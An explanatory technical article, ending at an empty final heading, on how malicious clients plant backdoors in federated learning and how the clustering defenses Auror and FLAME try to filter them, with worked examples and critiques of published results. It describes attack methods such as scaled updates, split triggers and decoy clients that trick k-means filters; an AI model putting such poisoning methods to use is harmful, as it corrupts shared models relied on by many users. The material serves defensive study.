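# Clustering client updates by cosine distance to stop backdoors in federated learning: FLAME, Auror and DeepSight

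## How a few clients can plant a backdoor, and how updates are compared

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. Phones, hospitals or other participants (the clients) each train a copy of a shared model on their own records and send only their changes to the model to a central server. The server averages these changes and sends the improved model back to the clients. The standard application is word suggestion on phone keyboards, and others include medical imaging and network intrusion detection.

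Since the server cannot see the clients' data, a client under an attacker's control can send updates that build a hidden behavior, a backdoor, into the shared model. Some defenses look for such clients by comparing updates, mainly their directions, and grouping clients whose updates are similar. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) keeps only the cluster holding a majority of the clients, then limits the size of each remaining update and adds random noise. How well this can work depends on what honest updates look like and how closely an attacker can imitate them.

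### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its basic algorithm, federated averaging. A round begins when the server picks a random subset of clients and sends each of them the current global model, which for a neural network is a long list of numbers, the weights. Each client goes on training from there, on its own data. The client update is the difference between the model the client ends with and the global model it received. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model. With n clients in the round, a global model G and updates u₁ to uₙ, the new global model is

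G′ = G + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

and the next round starts from G′. Common image classifiers and word predictors settle in fewer than 10,000 such rounds, according to Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, and clients keep updating the model after that for as long as it is in use.

The shared starting point matters when models are averaged. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models trained from different random weights, the result was bad, but when both models started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either model alone. A shared start also makes it sensible to compare updates within a round.

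The formula gives every client the same weight. The original algorithm did not: it weighted each client by its number of training examples. But the server has only the client's word for that number, and an attacker could overstate it to gain influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore weight all clients equally, and so do Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, their benchmark for attacks and defenses. (The field is not consistent about this. Dao and colleagues found published work on both versions, one of several reasons why results from different papers are hard to compare.)

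The server receives n updates, each a long list of numbers, and no data. The design keeps data on the clients because what people type on a phone includes passwords. But updates can leak private information too. McMahan and colleagues note that in a simple enough model, the nonzero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words a user entered. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic way of summing updates so that the server never sees any single one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that a server with secure aggregation cannot screen clients for anomalies. A defense that compares clients needs either the individual updates or a cryptographic way to compare them without seeing them.

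### What a backdoor is, and how many clients it takes

A backdoor is hidden behavior that makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer on inputs that contain a trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign classifier that reads a 30 km/h speed limit as 80. *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses a word predictor that completes "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". The trigger may be an artificial mark, such as a patch of pixels in the corner of a picture, or a natural feature of the scene, which works without anyone altering the input after training. For example, Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird.

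Two percentages describe the outcome of an attack. Backdoor accuracy, which many papers call attack success rate, is the share of trigger inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs the model gets right. The attacker wants high backdoor accuracy and unchanged main-task accuracy, because a visible drop in main-task accuracy would reveal the attack. Both percentages should be compared with those of a clean model. Some of a clean model's mistakes happen to match the attacker's answer, so backdoor accuracy can be above zero with no attacker present. Main-task accuracy can also be low without an attack. In FLAME's tests on Reddit posts, it was 22.7% before any attack because next-word prediction is hard.

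The malicious share, which the FLAME paper calls the poisoned model rate, is the fraction of the clients in a round that the attacker controls. Nguyen and colleagues assume that it stays below one half because their defense treats the majority as honest. Attacks can succeed with a much smaller share. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, one malicious client selected in a single round brought backdoor accuracy to 100%. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised participants were enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while an attacker who could alter only training data needed 400.

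A few clients can plant a backdoor largely because plain averaging sets no limit on how long an update may be. Dividing by n, the number of updates, shrinks them all equally, so an update ten times as long as the others moves the global model as far as ten of them pointing the same way.

The attacker's share of all clients can also differ considerably from its share in a given round. Dao and colleagues let the attacker control 10% of all clients. Their image tests draw 10 of 100 clients per round, so a round includes one malicious client on average, but some rounds have none and others have several. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of nineteen studies of attacks by several clients at once, found that most of the studies report only the attacker's share of all clients. This omission matters for a filter that relies on an honest majority, because the filter needs that majority in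 every round.

### Honest clients differ too

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every sample is drawn independently from the same distribution. Client data are rarely IID. A phone, for example, holds one person's messages, and McMahan and colleagues designed their method assuming that no single user's dataset represents the population. Client datasets that follow different distributions are called non-IID, and training on them makes honest updates differ as well.

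Rieger and colleagues describe the clients of a word predictor as groups of people who write about the same topic and send similar updates. A group can be a single person with a very unusual vocabulary. To a server that compares the directions of updates, this person can look much like an attacker. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) had already warned in *Attack of the Tails* that attempts to filter out attackers also filter out honest users with diverse data, and treated this as a question of fairness as much as accuracy.

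Experimenters either use non-IID data that is already divided by person, such as handwriting by writer or Reddit posts by user, or split a standard image set unevenly among clients. In the second case, they choose how uneven the split is. Dao and colleagues list published tests that set the usual parameter for this between 0.2 and 0.9, where a lower value means more uneven data. A filter that looks reliable at one end of that range may not be reliable at the other.

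### Direction and length

An update is a vector, so it has a length and a direction. The length is the Euclidean norm (also called the L2 norm), the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₚ²)

Cosine distance compares directions. It is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries. The distance is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for vectors in opposite directions.

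Suppose a model has only two weights and receives three updates, a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (5, 0). Since b = 2a, it points in the same direction as a, but its norm is 10 instead of 5. The vector c has the same norm as a but points in a different direction.

| Pair | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a and b | 0 | 5.0 |
| a and c | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| b and c | 0.4 | 8.1 |

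The vector closest to a is c by Euclidean distance but b by cosine distance, which is zero between a and b. A defender who wants to know what a client was training for has reason to prefer cosine distance, because an attacker can lengthen an update at will without changing its direction. Honest clients also send updates of different lengths, for example because they hold different amounts of data. *FedSurrogate* (2026), a defense that clusters by cosine distance, gives this as its reason for not using Euclidean distance.

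FLAME describes comparing the angle between updates, but its formula and algorithm compare full client models, meaning the global model plus the update. If the global model in the example is (0, 50), the client models are (3, 54), (6, 58) and (5, 50). The cosine distance is then about 0.0011 between the first two and about 0.0010 between the first and the third. Doubling an update now changes the angle, and every distance is close to zero because all the client models include the same large global model. Nguyen and colleagues' remark that scaling up an update leaves cosine distances unaffected is therefore exactly true of updates but only approximately true of client models. How good the approximation is depends on how long updates are relative to the global model. The two-weight example is no guide to that ratio in FLAME's test networks, which have between about 400,000 and 20 million weights.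 For length, the algorithm does use the update, by taking the Euclidean distance from the global model to each client model.

### What poisoned models look like

Nguyen and colleagues sort poisoned models into three types by angle and length. A model with a large angle has an ordinary length but points away from the honest majority, because the client's training concentrated heavily on the backdoor. Cosine distance detects this type. A model with a large magnitude points nearly the same way as the honest ones but is much longer, so it dominates the average. This shows up in the norm but hardly at all in the cosine distance. The third type is close to the honest models in both angle and length. Nguyen and colleagues concede that no filter is guaranteed to find every such model, since the attacker controls both quantities. They designed their filter to remove models with large angles and left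 the rest to the later steps.

This division of labor relies on what Rieger and colleagues call the adversary's dilemma. A filter can find a model that has learned the backdoor well, because it differs from honest models, while a model that has learned it only weakly may pass the filter but is then outweighed by the honest majority in the average. The argument assumes that no model can be similar enough to honest ones to pass the filter and still strong enough to carry the backdoor into the average. Only experiments can show whether that is true.

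Four attacks recur in those experiments. Constrain-and-scale, from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, produces poisoned models that stay close to normal ones on the measure a detector uses, such as cosine similarity, but carry extra weight in the average. The distributed backdoor attack in *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) splits the trigger among several malicious clients, so that no single update reflects all of it. The edge-case attack of Wang and colleagues attaches the backdoor to rare inputs that honest clients are unlikely to hold, such as pictures of Southwest airplanes, which the model then labels as trucks. Their projected gradient descent attack keeps the poisoned model within a set distance of the global model, so that a check on the update's length finds nothing unusual.

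Splitting the trigger helps the distributed attack less than its reputation suggests. Xie and colleagues reported that on handwritten digits the attack still had 89% backdoor accuracy after 50 rounds, against 21% for one attacker with the complete trigger, but the distributed attack used four attackers. Lian and colleagues tested the effects of splitting and of the number of attackers separately in 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised backdoor accuracy in every configuration where they measured it, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. With equal tuning, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed backdoor accuracy by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, and the aggregation defenses in the study filtered split and complete triggers alike. Whether a defense holds up against this attack therefore probably depends more on the share of malicious clients in the test than on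 the splitting.

### Why group updates at all

Checking main-task accuracy catches attacks that ruin the model, but a successful backdoor leaves that accuracy unchanged. The server cannot test for the backdoor directly because it does not know the trigger. A single update contains millions of numbers and is hard to judge on its own, so the server relies on comparing it with the other updates from the same round, assuming that most of them are honest. It groups clients whose updates agree and treats agreement among many clients as evidence of honesty.

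Researchers have drawn four different conclusions from this. Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016), in *AUROR*, use the features that poisoning visibly shifts to divide clients into two groups, and distrust the smaller one. Nguyen and colleagues object to fixing the number of groups in advance. Their method, FLAME, uses HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups without needing to know how many there are. FLAME keeps the majority cluster and relies on clipping and noise to deal with any poisoned model inside it. Rieger and colleagues, from the same laboratory, answer that removing whatever deviates also removes honest clients with unusual data, and they prefer to inspect what each model seems to have learned from before rejecting anyone. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, argue that any outlier filter leaves room for an attacker who deviates only slightly, so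 the server must also repair the model after averaging, using its own small, clean dataset. Much of the disagreement is about whether, in practice, honest clients with varied data form the largest dense cluster, and whether clipping and noise can remove the effects of poisoned models in that cluster while keeping accuracy, computation and privacy acceptable.

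## Auror: split the clients in two and distrust the smaller group

Shen and colleagues designed Auror in 2016, before most of the attacks described above, for a system in which each client adds random noise to what it sends the server to protect privacy. They call the numbers a client sends its "masked features". Each is the noisy gradient for one weight, in effect one entry of a client update. Auror looks at these entries one at a time and never compares the directions of whole updates.

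Auror also assumes a more limited attacker than later work does. The attacker controls fewer than half of the clients, which may collude, and can tamper only with their training data. It tries to make the model classify one class of images as another, for example every 1 as a 3. In that case the whole class of 1s is the trigger, and backdoor accuracy is the share of 1s that the model classifies as 3s.

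Shen and colleagues observed that poisoned data visibly shifts some features, which they call indicative features, and leaves most unchanged. On an indicative feature, the honest majority should have similar values, and the malicious clients should have values that differ from the majority's.

### From single weights to suspects

The server does not know the attacker's goal, so it first has to find out which features are indicative. For each feature, it divides the clients into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that places every point in the group whose average is nearest. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses k-means on single numbers in its own filter. The filter starts with a dividing line at the average of all values. It then averages the values on each side and moves the line to the midpoint between those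 two averages, and repeats these two steps until the line stops moving.

A feature counts as indicative if the two group averages are further apart than a threshold α. Auror sets α to 0.02 for handwritten digits and 0.0045 for traffic signs. It runs this step only on the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), when honest and malicious clients differ enough, which also saves computation.

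Suppose six clients send the values 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.008 and 0.009 for some weight. The line starts at 0.0045, which splits the clients into groups that average 0.0025 and 0.0085. The line then moves to 0.0055 and stays there. Because the averages are 0.006 apart, the server would ignore this feature under the threshold for digits, but under the one for traffic signs it would treat the feature as indicative and suspect the last two clients.

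On each indicative feature, the server marks a group as suspicious if it holds fewer than half of the clients. The server flags a client as malicious if it is in the suspicious group on more than half of the indicative features. This second threshold, τ = 50%, protects honest clients that look unusual on a few features by chance. The server then retrains the model without the flagged clients.

### Tests on digits and traffic signs

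Shen and colleagues tested Auror with 30 clients on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images in 43 classes. Each client had 2,000 digits or 1,300 signs. In the digit test, a malicious client kept only its images of one digit, copied them until they filled its dataset, and labeled them all as another digit. The researchers did this for every pair of digits. For traffic signs, they tried two pairs, bicycle crossings labeled as wild animal crossings and 20 km/h limits labeled as 80 km/h.

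In the table, the figures for the undefended digit model are averages over digit pairs, and the traffic-sign figures are for the bicycle pair. Accuracy loss is the drop in main-task accuracy, in percentage points, from a clean model, which scored 86% on digits and 84% on signs.

| Test | Malicious share | Backdoor accuracy, no defense | Backdoor accuracy, Auror | Accuracy loss, no defense | Accuracy loss, Auror |
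| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 10% | 65% | under 5% | 9 | 0 |
| Digits | 20% | 91% | under 5% | 16 | 1 |
| Digits | 30% | 96% | under 5% | 24 | 3 |
| Traffic signs | 10% | 31% | 1% | 2 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 20% | 18% | 2% | 3 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 30% | 79% | 2% | 9 | 0 |

Auror found every malicious client in all of these settings. The few indicative features all belonged to the network's final layer. When 30% of the clients labeled 7s as 8s, for instance, there were 64 such features. Two honest clients fell into the suspicious group on three of these features, far below the 50% threshold for classifying a client as malicious.

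These are good results against a blatant attack. A client that trains only on mislabeled images of one digit will send an unusual update, and the honest clients in these tests held equal shares of one standard dataset.

### Does evasion weaken the attack?

An attacker who knows about Auror can try to keep the shift below α by using fewer malicious clients or poisoning less of their data. Shen and colleagues argue that either change makes the attack too weak to matter. On digits, Auror detected even a single malicious client among 30. On traffic signs, it detected a single attacker only 60% of the time, but backdoor accuracy with one attacker was just 3%.

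Shen and colleagues' results for the second strategy are less reassuring. With 20% malicious clients labeling 5s as 3s, Auror detected all of them when 18% of their data was poisoned but none when 14% was. In the latter case, the model still misclassified 34% of the 5s as 3s. They count this as a failed attack. It is much weaker than an attack with fully poisoned data, but a model that misclassified a third of the targeted speed limit signs would be hard to call safe.

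Poisoning less data did not reliably weaken the attack on traffic signs either. When 20% of clients were malicious and poisoned half of their data, backdoor accuracy before any removal was 31%, compared with 13% when they poisoned 70%. Auror detected only a third of the malicious clients at 50% poisoning and 70% of them at 70% poisoning. Across individual runs with 90% of the data poisoned, backdoor accuracy ranged from 1.6% to 57.8%.

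The argument also covers only attackers who change nothing but their data. Constrain-and-scale, published two years later, lets an attacker stay close to honest models while giving up less of the backdoor.

### Two groups, whether or not anyone is malicious

K-means set to find two groups always splits the data in two, even when the data have no natural division. Nguyen and colleagues object that if no client is malicious, a defense that always removes the smaller group discards honest updates and lowers accuracy.

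This objection is stronger against two-group clustering in general than against Auror, which uses α to prevent the problem. If all clients are honest and their values are close together, no feature is indicative and the server removes no one. But the result then depends on α, as the six clients above show. Shen and colleagues say that the right value depends on the distribution of the training data, which the server in federated learning cannot see. They also say that Auror barely changes accuracy when there is no attack, but all the results in their tables include malicious clients.

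Later defenses deal with the problem in several ways. Lesaignoux and colleagues compute a similarity score for each client and propose a test for whether to split the clients at all. In the test's basic form, the server accepts two groups only if the largest gap between neighboring scores is much bigger than the average gap, and the group averages differ by at least 0.02 and are far apart relative to the spread within the groups. In their own experiments, they skip the test and accept the split. *FedSV* (2025) adds a penalty for each extra group, so all clients stay together unless their scores are far enough apart to justify a second group. *FLAegis* (2025) uses spectral clustering, which can infer the number of groups from the similarities between clients, because the number of attackers is unknown and may change from round to round.

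Other defenses also split the clients into two groups but don't assume that the smaller one is malicious. *FedGrad* (2023) treats the client closest to its neighbors as honest and rejects the group without that client. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) rejects the group that is further on average from the previous global model.

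### Decoys and second backdoors

Choosing the right group doesn't help if poisoned and honest models are in the same one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause this by using as many different backdoors as there are groups. Counting the honest models, there are then more kinds of model than groups, so at least one kind of poisoned model is likely to end up with the honest ones. The attacker can get the same effect by having a few clients send decoys, which are models that carry no backdoor and are far from all the others.

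An example with ten clients, each sending one number, shows how a decoy works. Six honest clients send 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2. The attacker controls the other four and at first uses them all for the backdoor, sending 9, 10, 10 and 11. K-means separates the honest clients from the poisoned ones, and the server correctly rejects the smaller group.

Now the attacker changes one of the 10s to 100. K-means looks for the split with the smallest total squared distance between the values and their group averages:

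| Split | Group averages | Total squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest clients / poisoned clients and decoy | 1 and 32.5 | 6,081 |
| Honest and poisoned clients / decoy | 4 and 100 | 168 |

The second split is far better by this measure, so k-means puts the decoy in its own group. The server rejects that group because it is smaller and averages the other nine values. The average is 4, whereas the honest clients alone would have given 1. The attacker loses one client but gets three past the filter. A second backdoor works just as well. If two of the attacker's clients send 10 and two send 30, k-means isolates the 30s and leaves the 10s with the honest clients.

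Rejecting the group further from the global model would also remove only the decoy. Running k-means again on the remaining nine clients would expose the poisoned ones in this example, but the server would then need a rule for when to stop splitting, which is the same problem as before.

A decoy against Auror would need extreme values on most of the features that the server ends up using. A client that can send any numbers can do this easily, and the extreme values also make more features look indicative. It is harder for the attacker Shen and colleagues assumed, who can only alter training data. FLAME counters decoys by treating every model outside its majority cluster as an outlier.

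### Auror in FLAME's comparison

Nguyen and colleagues tested Auror against constrain-and-scale on three datasets: Reddit posts for word prediction, the CIFAR-10 image set, and network traffic from household devices.

| Dataset | Main-task accuracy, no attack | Backdoor / main-task accuracy, no defense | Backdoor / main-task accuracy, Auror |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | 22.7% | 100% / 22.6% | 100% / 22.5% |
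| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 81.9% / 89.8% | 100% / 26.1% |
| Device traffic | 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 96.6% |

Auror did not stop the backdoor on any of the three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the model was worse in both respects than with no defense. Nguyen and colleagues explain that defenses of this kind remove many honest updates and too few poisoned ones, so a larger share of the remaining clients is malicious. They report that Auror's removal precision (the share of removed models that were poisoned) was 0% on all three datasets.

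However, the explanation does not fit their CIFAR-10 figures. They report that 90% of the models Auror admitted were honest. They also report a malicious share of 20% in their image tests, so if Auror had removed no poisoned models, at most 80% of those it admitted would have been honest. It is therefore unclear how many clients Auror removed in the CIFAR-10 test, or why main-task accuracy fell to 26.1%.

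These results come from a rival team. Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented Auror and ran it on datasets for which Shen and colleagues had published no value of α. They also used an attack that Auror's threat model excludes. The comparison is good evidence that Auror does not transfer easily to new data and stronger attackers, but weaker evidence about how well a carefully tuned version would perform.

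Nguyen and colleagues also tried k-means as the first stage of a defense with a fixed clipping bound and noise level. On CIFAR-10, this defense left backdoor accuracy at 51.9% and main-task accuracy at 60.2%, compared with 0% and 89.9% for FLAME. Since FLAME also sets its clipping and noise differently, the test does not show how much of the gap is due to k-means.

### When honest data differ

Auror assumes that honest clients have similar data. *BoBa* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) criticizes earlier backdoor detection in general for making the same assumption.

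*SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an independent benchmark, shows how much this matters. It tested Auror and sixteen other defenses on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with IID data and with a moderately uneven split. Clients sent updates after either a single local step or several epochs of training, depending on the training scheme. The table shows backdoor accuracy averaged over the benchmark's targeted attacks, most of which were backdoors.

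| Dataset and local training | IID: plain averaging | IID: Auror | Non-IID: plain averaging | Non-IID: Auror |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, one step | 77.7% | 13.4% | 62.5% | 67.7% |
| MNIST, several epochs | 90.9% | 19.1% | 75.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, one step | 72.2% | 8.7% | 62.0% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-10, several epochs | 41.6% | 17.9% | 55.8% | 56.7% |

With IID data, Auror works well in all four settings, including on CIFAR-10, where Nguyen and colleagues had found it useless against constrain-and-scale. With non-IID data, which federated learning usually has to work with, it does about as well as no defense in three of the four. It does better on CIFAR-10 with one local step, but main-task accuracy there is 44.3%, compared with 55.0% for plain averaging.

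## FLAME's filter: keep the one dense cluster that holds a majority

Auror fixes the number of groups, whereas FLAME, by Nguyen and colleagues, sets a minimum size for the trusted group. In each round, FLAME looks for one dense cluster with more than half of the clients, clips and averages the models in that cluster, and discards the rest.

The server first computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients, which for 100 clients means 4,950 distances. It then runs HDBSCAN on them. This algorithm finds groups whose members have close neighbors, however many such groups there are, and labels the points outside them as outliers. (Its documentation calls outliers "noise", which has nothing to do with the random noise that FLAME adds to the model later.)

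### How HDBSCAN finds the cluster

FLAME sets HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size, the smallest group that counts as a cluster, to n/2 + 1, or 51 out of 100 clients. It sets min_samples, which determines how crowded a point's surroundings must be, to 1. The *API Reference* for hdbscan, the Python library whose implementation Nguyen and colleagues follow, lists this second setting. HDBSCAN draws a circle around each point just wide enough to hold min_samples points. If the distance between two points is smaller than either circle's radius, HDBSCAN uses the larger radius as the distance instead, which pushes isolated points away from everything else. The count includes the point itself, so with a value of 1 every radius is zero and the distances don't change.

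With these settings, the procedure has five steps:

1. Build a minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all clients with the smallest total distance.
2. Start with every client on its own and go through the links from shortest to longest. Each link merges two groups into a larger one, and HDBSCAN records every merge in a second tree.
3. Keep as candidates all groups in the merge tree with at least n/2 + 1 members.
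4. Give each candidate a stability score, which depends on its size and on the distance at which it formed.
5. Return the candidate with the best score as the majority cluster and label everyone else an outlier.

Because a cluster must hold more than half the clients, the filter can never produce two clusters. Two separate groups of that size would need more clients than there are. Any two groups in the merge tree are either separate or nested, so all the candidates are nested, and the stability score only determines how far out to draw the boundary. If exactly half of the clients are malicious, neither side can reach the minimum size alone. When Nguyen and colleagues tested that case, the filter admitted everyone.

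### An example with seven clients

Suppose five honest clients send updates that point at 0, 3, 7, 12 and 35 degrees, all in one plane, and two malicious clients send updates at 70 and 72 degrees. Half of seven plus one is 4.5, which rounds down to a minimum cluster size of 4. HDBSCAN merges the clients in this order:

| Link | Cosine distance | Group after the merge | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
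| 70° to 72° | 0.0006 | 70, 72 | 2 |
| 0° to 3° | 0.0014 | 0, 3 | 2 |
| 3° to 7° | 0.0024 | 0, 3, 7 | 3 |
| 7° to 12° | 0.0038 | 0, 3, 7, 12 | 4 |
| 12° to 35° | 0.0795 | 0, 3, 7, 12, 35 | 5 |
| 35° to 70° | 0.1808 | all | 7 |

The two poisoned updates are the closest pair, but a pair is too small to be a cluster. Three groups are large enough: the first four clients, all five honest clients, and all the clients together.

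HDBSCAN measures density as one divided by distance. Nguyen and colleagues give no formula for stability, but a simple version multiplies a group's size by the range of densities over which its membership stays the same. The group of four forms at a density of 263 and lasts until the fifth client joins at 13, so its stability is about 4 × 250, or 1,000. The group of five has a stability of 35, and the group of seven has 39. The server admits the first four clients and rejects the other three.

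One of those three, the client at 35 degrees, is honest. It may have unusual data, like the person with a rare vocabulary in a word-prediction system, but the filter rejects it along with the attackers. The filter would also reject it in a round with only the five honest clients, because the minimum cluster size would be 3 and the same score would again select the first four. Nguyen and colleagues criticize two-group clustering for discarding honest updates when nobody is malicious. Their own filter can do that too, although it always keeps a majority.

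Because min_samples is low, a client needs just one close neighbor to join a group. Suppose the attackers move from 70 and 72 degrees to 16 and 20. HDBSCAN links 12 to 16 and 16 to 20 before it links 7 to 12, and the first group to reach the minimum size has six members, including both attackers. The attacker at 20 degrees is 8 degrees from the nearest honest client, a wider gap than any between neighbors among the first four clients, but the attacker at 16 degrees connects it to the group. Nguyen and colleagues anticipate attacks that close the gap like this, and rely on clipping and noise to deal with them.

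### The same settings in the hdbscan library

The hdbscan library condenses the merge tree before it looks for stable clusters, which is a different order from the one in Nguyen and colleagues' appendix. It starts from the group of all clients and follows the merges backward. A split counts only if both parts reach the minimum cluster size. Otherwise, the library treats the points in a part that is too small as "falling out" of the cluster, which continues without them. With a minimum above half the clients, no split counts. The library therefore finds a single cluster, the group of all clients, which shrinks as clients fall out of it.

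The library can return a single cluster only if the user turns on an option called allow_single_cluster, and the same is true of scikit-learn's *HDBSCAN*, another widely used implementation. The appendix mentions only the minimum cluster size and min_samples. If someone sets only these two values, every client is labelled −1, meaning outlier, and the server has no updates to average.

With the option on, the library keeps the clients that remain until the group finally breaks into parts that are all too small. This is the smallest group that qualifies. In the seven-client example, it is the same group of four, but the two procedures can differ. Suppose the fifth honest client is at 18 degrees instead of 35. The simple stability score now favors the group of five by about 900 to 321, so the procedure in the appendix would admit all the honest clients. The library would still stop at four and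 reject a client only 6 degrees from its neighbor. Whenever clients join the group one at a time, the library admits a bare majority, no matter how similar the others are. (A different formula for stability could move the boundary in the appendix's version, so the size of this discrepancy is uncertain.)

Two other defaults can change the filter without raising an error. If the user leaves min_samples unset, hdbscan sets it to the minimum cluster size. In the example, this would raise the distance between the two attackers from 0.0006 to 0.5, because the circle around each of them would have to include four clients. By default, the library also treats its input as coordinates and computes Euclidean distances between them. A user who has already computed cosine distances must declare them as "precomputed". Otherwise, the library treats each client's row of distances as that client's coordinates.

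### DBSCAN and its fixed radius

HDBSCAN grew out of a simpler algorithm, DBSCAN, which needs a radius in advance. DBSCAN links points that lie within this radius of each other, provided that enough other points are nearby, and each connected set of points is a cluster. If a single near neighbor is enough, the result for the seven clients depends on the radius as follows:

| Radius | Groups of two or more |
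| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | the two attackers |
| 0.01 | the first four honest clients; the two attackers |
| 0.1 | all five honest clients; the two attackers |
| 0.2 | everyone |

A radius of 0.1 would be ideal here, but the server can't know that because it can't see which clients are honest. The right value also changes during training. Nguyen and colleagues found on three datasets that honest updates get shorter in later rounds, so client models get closer together. A radius that separates attackers from honest clients early on may later be wide enough to include both.

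HDBSCAN avoids the choice of a radius by considering every one. Cutting the merge tree at a given distance yields the clusters that DBSCAN would find with that radius, apart from some points at the edges. The scikit-learn documentation describes HDBSCAN as running DBSCAN over varying radii and looking for the clustering that is most stable across them. HDBSCAN can therefore find clusters of different densities in the same data, which DBSCAN cannot do with a single radius. FLAME benefits little from this because it keeps only one cluster.

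FLAME can work without HDBSCAN. Nguyen and colleagues also built a version in which two servers compute on encrypted shares of the models, so that neither server sees a client's model. HDBSCAN builds a minimum spanning tree, which takes a lot of computation in that setting, so they use DBSCAN instead and find the radius by binary search. They report a negligible loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, DBSCAN removed all poisoned models, while HDBSCAN had let some through. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience* (Yordanov, 2025), a thesis on running FLAME under encryption, makes the same replacement and keeps the majority rule. The requirement that a cluster hold more than half of the clients therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm that finds it.

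### No number of groups to exploit

Nguyen and colleagues chose this design mainly because an attacker can exploit any fixed number of clusters by varying the number of backdoors from round to round. HDBSCAN finds the number of clusters itself, but with ordinary settings the server must still decide which ones to trust. In one of their illustrations, some malicious clients plant a backdoor while others send random models as decoys, and HDBSCAN finds three clusters. With the minimum cluster size set above half the number of models, the server no longer has to choose, because HDBSCAN treats every model outside the majority cluster as an outlier, even if it belongs to a tight group.

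The decoy that defeated k-means fails against FLAME's filter. A majority of the ten clients in that example is six, and the six honest clients form a group once HDBSCAN has used the links of length 1. The nearest poisoned value is 7 away. The filter therefore admits the six honest models and rejects both the decoy and the poisoned models that the decoy was meant to protect. The result is the same if the attacker replaces the decoy with a second backdoor.

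Nguyen and colleagues tested this on real network traffic from household devices, with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. They split the malicious clients evenly among one, two, four or eight backdoors, each based on a different type of attack by the Mirai malware, so each backdoor had between 5 and 40 clients. They also ran the system with no backdoor for comparison. Backdoor accuracy was 0% in every case. The filter's removal precision was 95.2%, and all the models it admitted were honest.

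Because 100% of the admitted models were honest, the filter removed all 40 poisoned ones. Poisoned models made up 95.2% of those removed, and 40 is 95.2% of 42, so the filter must also have removed two honest models, leaving 58 clients in the average. The result was the same for every number of backdoors. In a second experiment, each of the 40 malicious clients planted four backdoors at once, and FLAME again stopped them all.

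The test confirms that the filter still works when attackers are divided among several backdoors. It is less demanding than it may sound, because even all 40 malicious clients together are too few to form a cluster, and dividing them only makes their groups smaller. They could succeed only by joining the honest group, and training for different backdoors does not bring them closer to it. A harder test would combine several backdoors with an attempt to stay near the honest models.

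FLAME also keeps no record of past rounds. It recomputes the minimum cluster size from the clients present in each round, so clients can come and go, and a client rejected in one round can take part in the next. In another test by Nguyen and colleagues, each round drew between 60 and 90 clients at random from a population of 100, of which 25 were malicious, and backdoor accuracy stayed at 0%. However, the test guaranteed an honest majority in every round, because even a round of 60 clients that included all 25 malicious ones would have been only 42% malicious.

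### Removing the models that matter most

Nguyen and colleagues designed the filter to remove only poisoned models with a high attack impact, which point in a very different direction from the honest ones, because a stricter filter would also remove more honest clients and lower main-task accuracy.

Their results for the filter against constrain-and-scale show how it behaves in practice:

| Dataset | Removal precision | Admitted honest share |
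| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | 22.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 86.2% |
| Device traffic | 59.5% | 100% |

On Reddit and device traffic, the filter removed all the poisoned models, but it also removed some honest ones. On Reddit, it removed about 3.5 honest models for every poisoned one. This is to be expected when few clients are malicious, because the filter rejects everything outside a compact majority.

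The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker. In the image tests, 20% of clients were malicious, so a server that removed clients at random would average 20% removal precision, and 80% of the clients it admitted would be honest. FLAME's filter did only slightly better than that. Backdoor accuracy was still 0%, which FLAME attributes to the noise.

The filter may still have done its stated task, if the poisoned models it admitted were the harmless ones. The two percentages count models and don't measure how much damage each could do. To settle the question, one would have to average the admitted models without clipping or noise, measure backdoor accuracy, and compare it with the result of removing the same number of clients at random. Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter with very little noise and no clipping on device traffic, where 40 of 100 clients were malicious. Backdoor accuracy fell to 0%,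 whereas the same noise without the filter left it at 100%. On that dataset, at least, the filter removed the models that carried the backdoor.

### Updates or client models?

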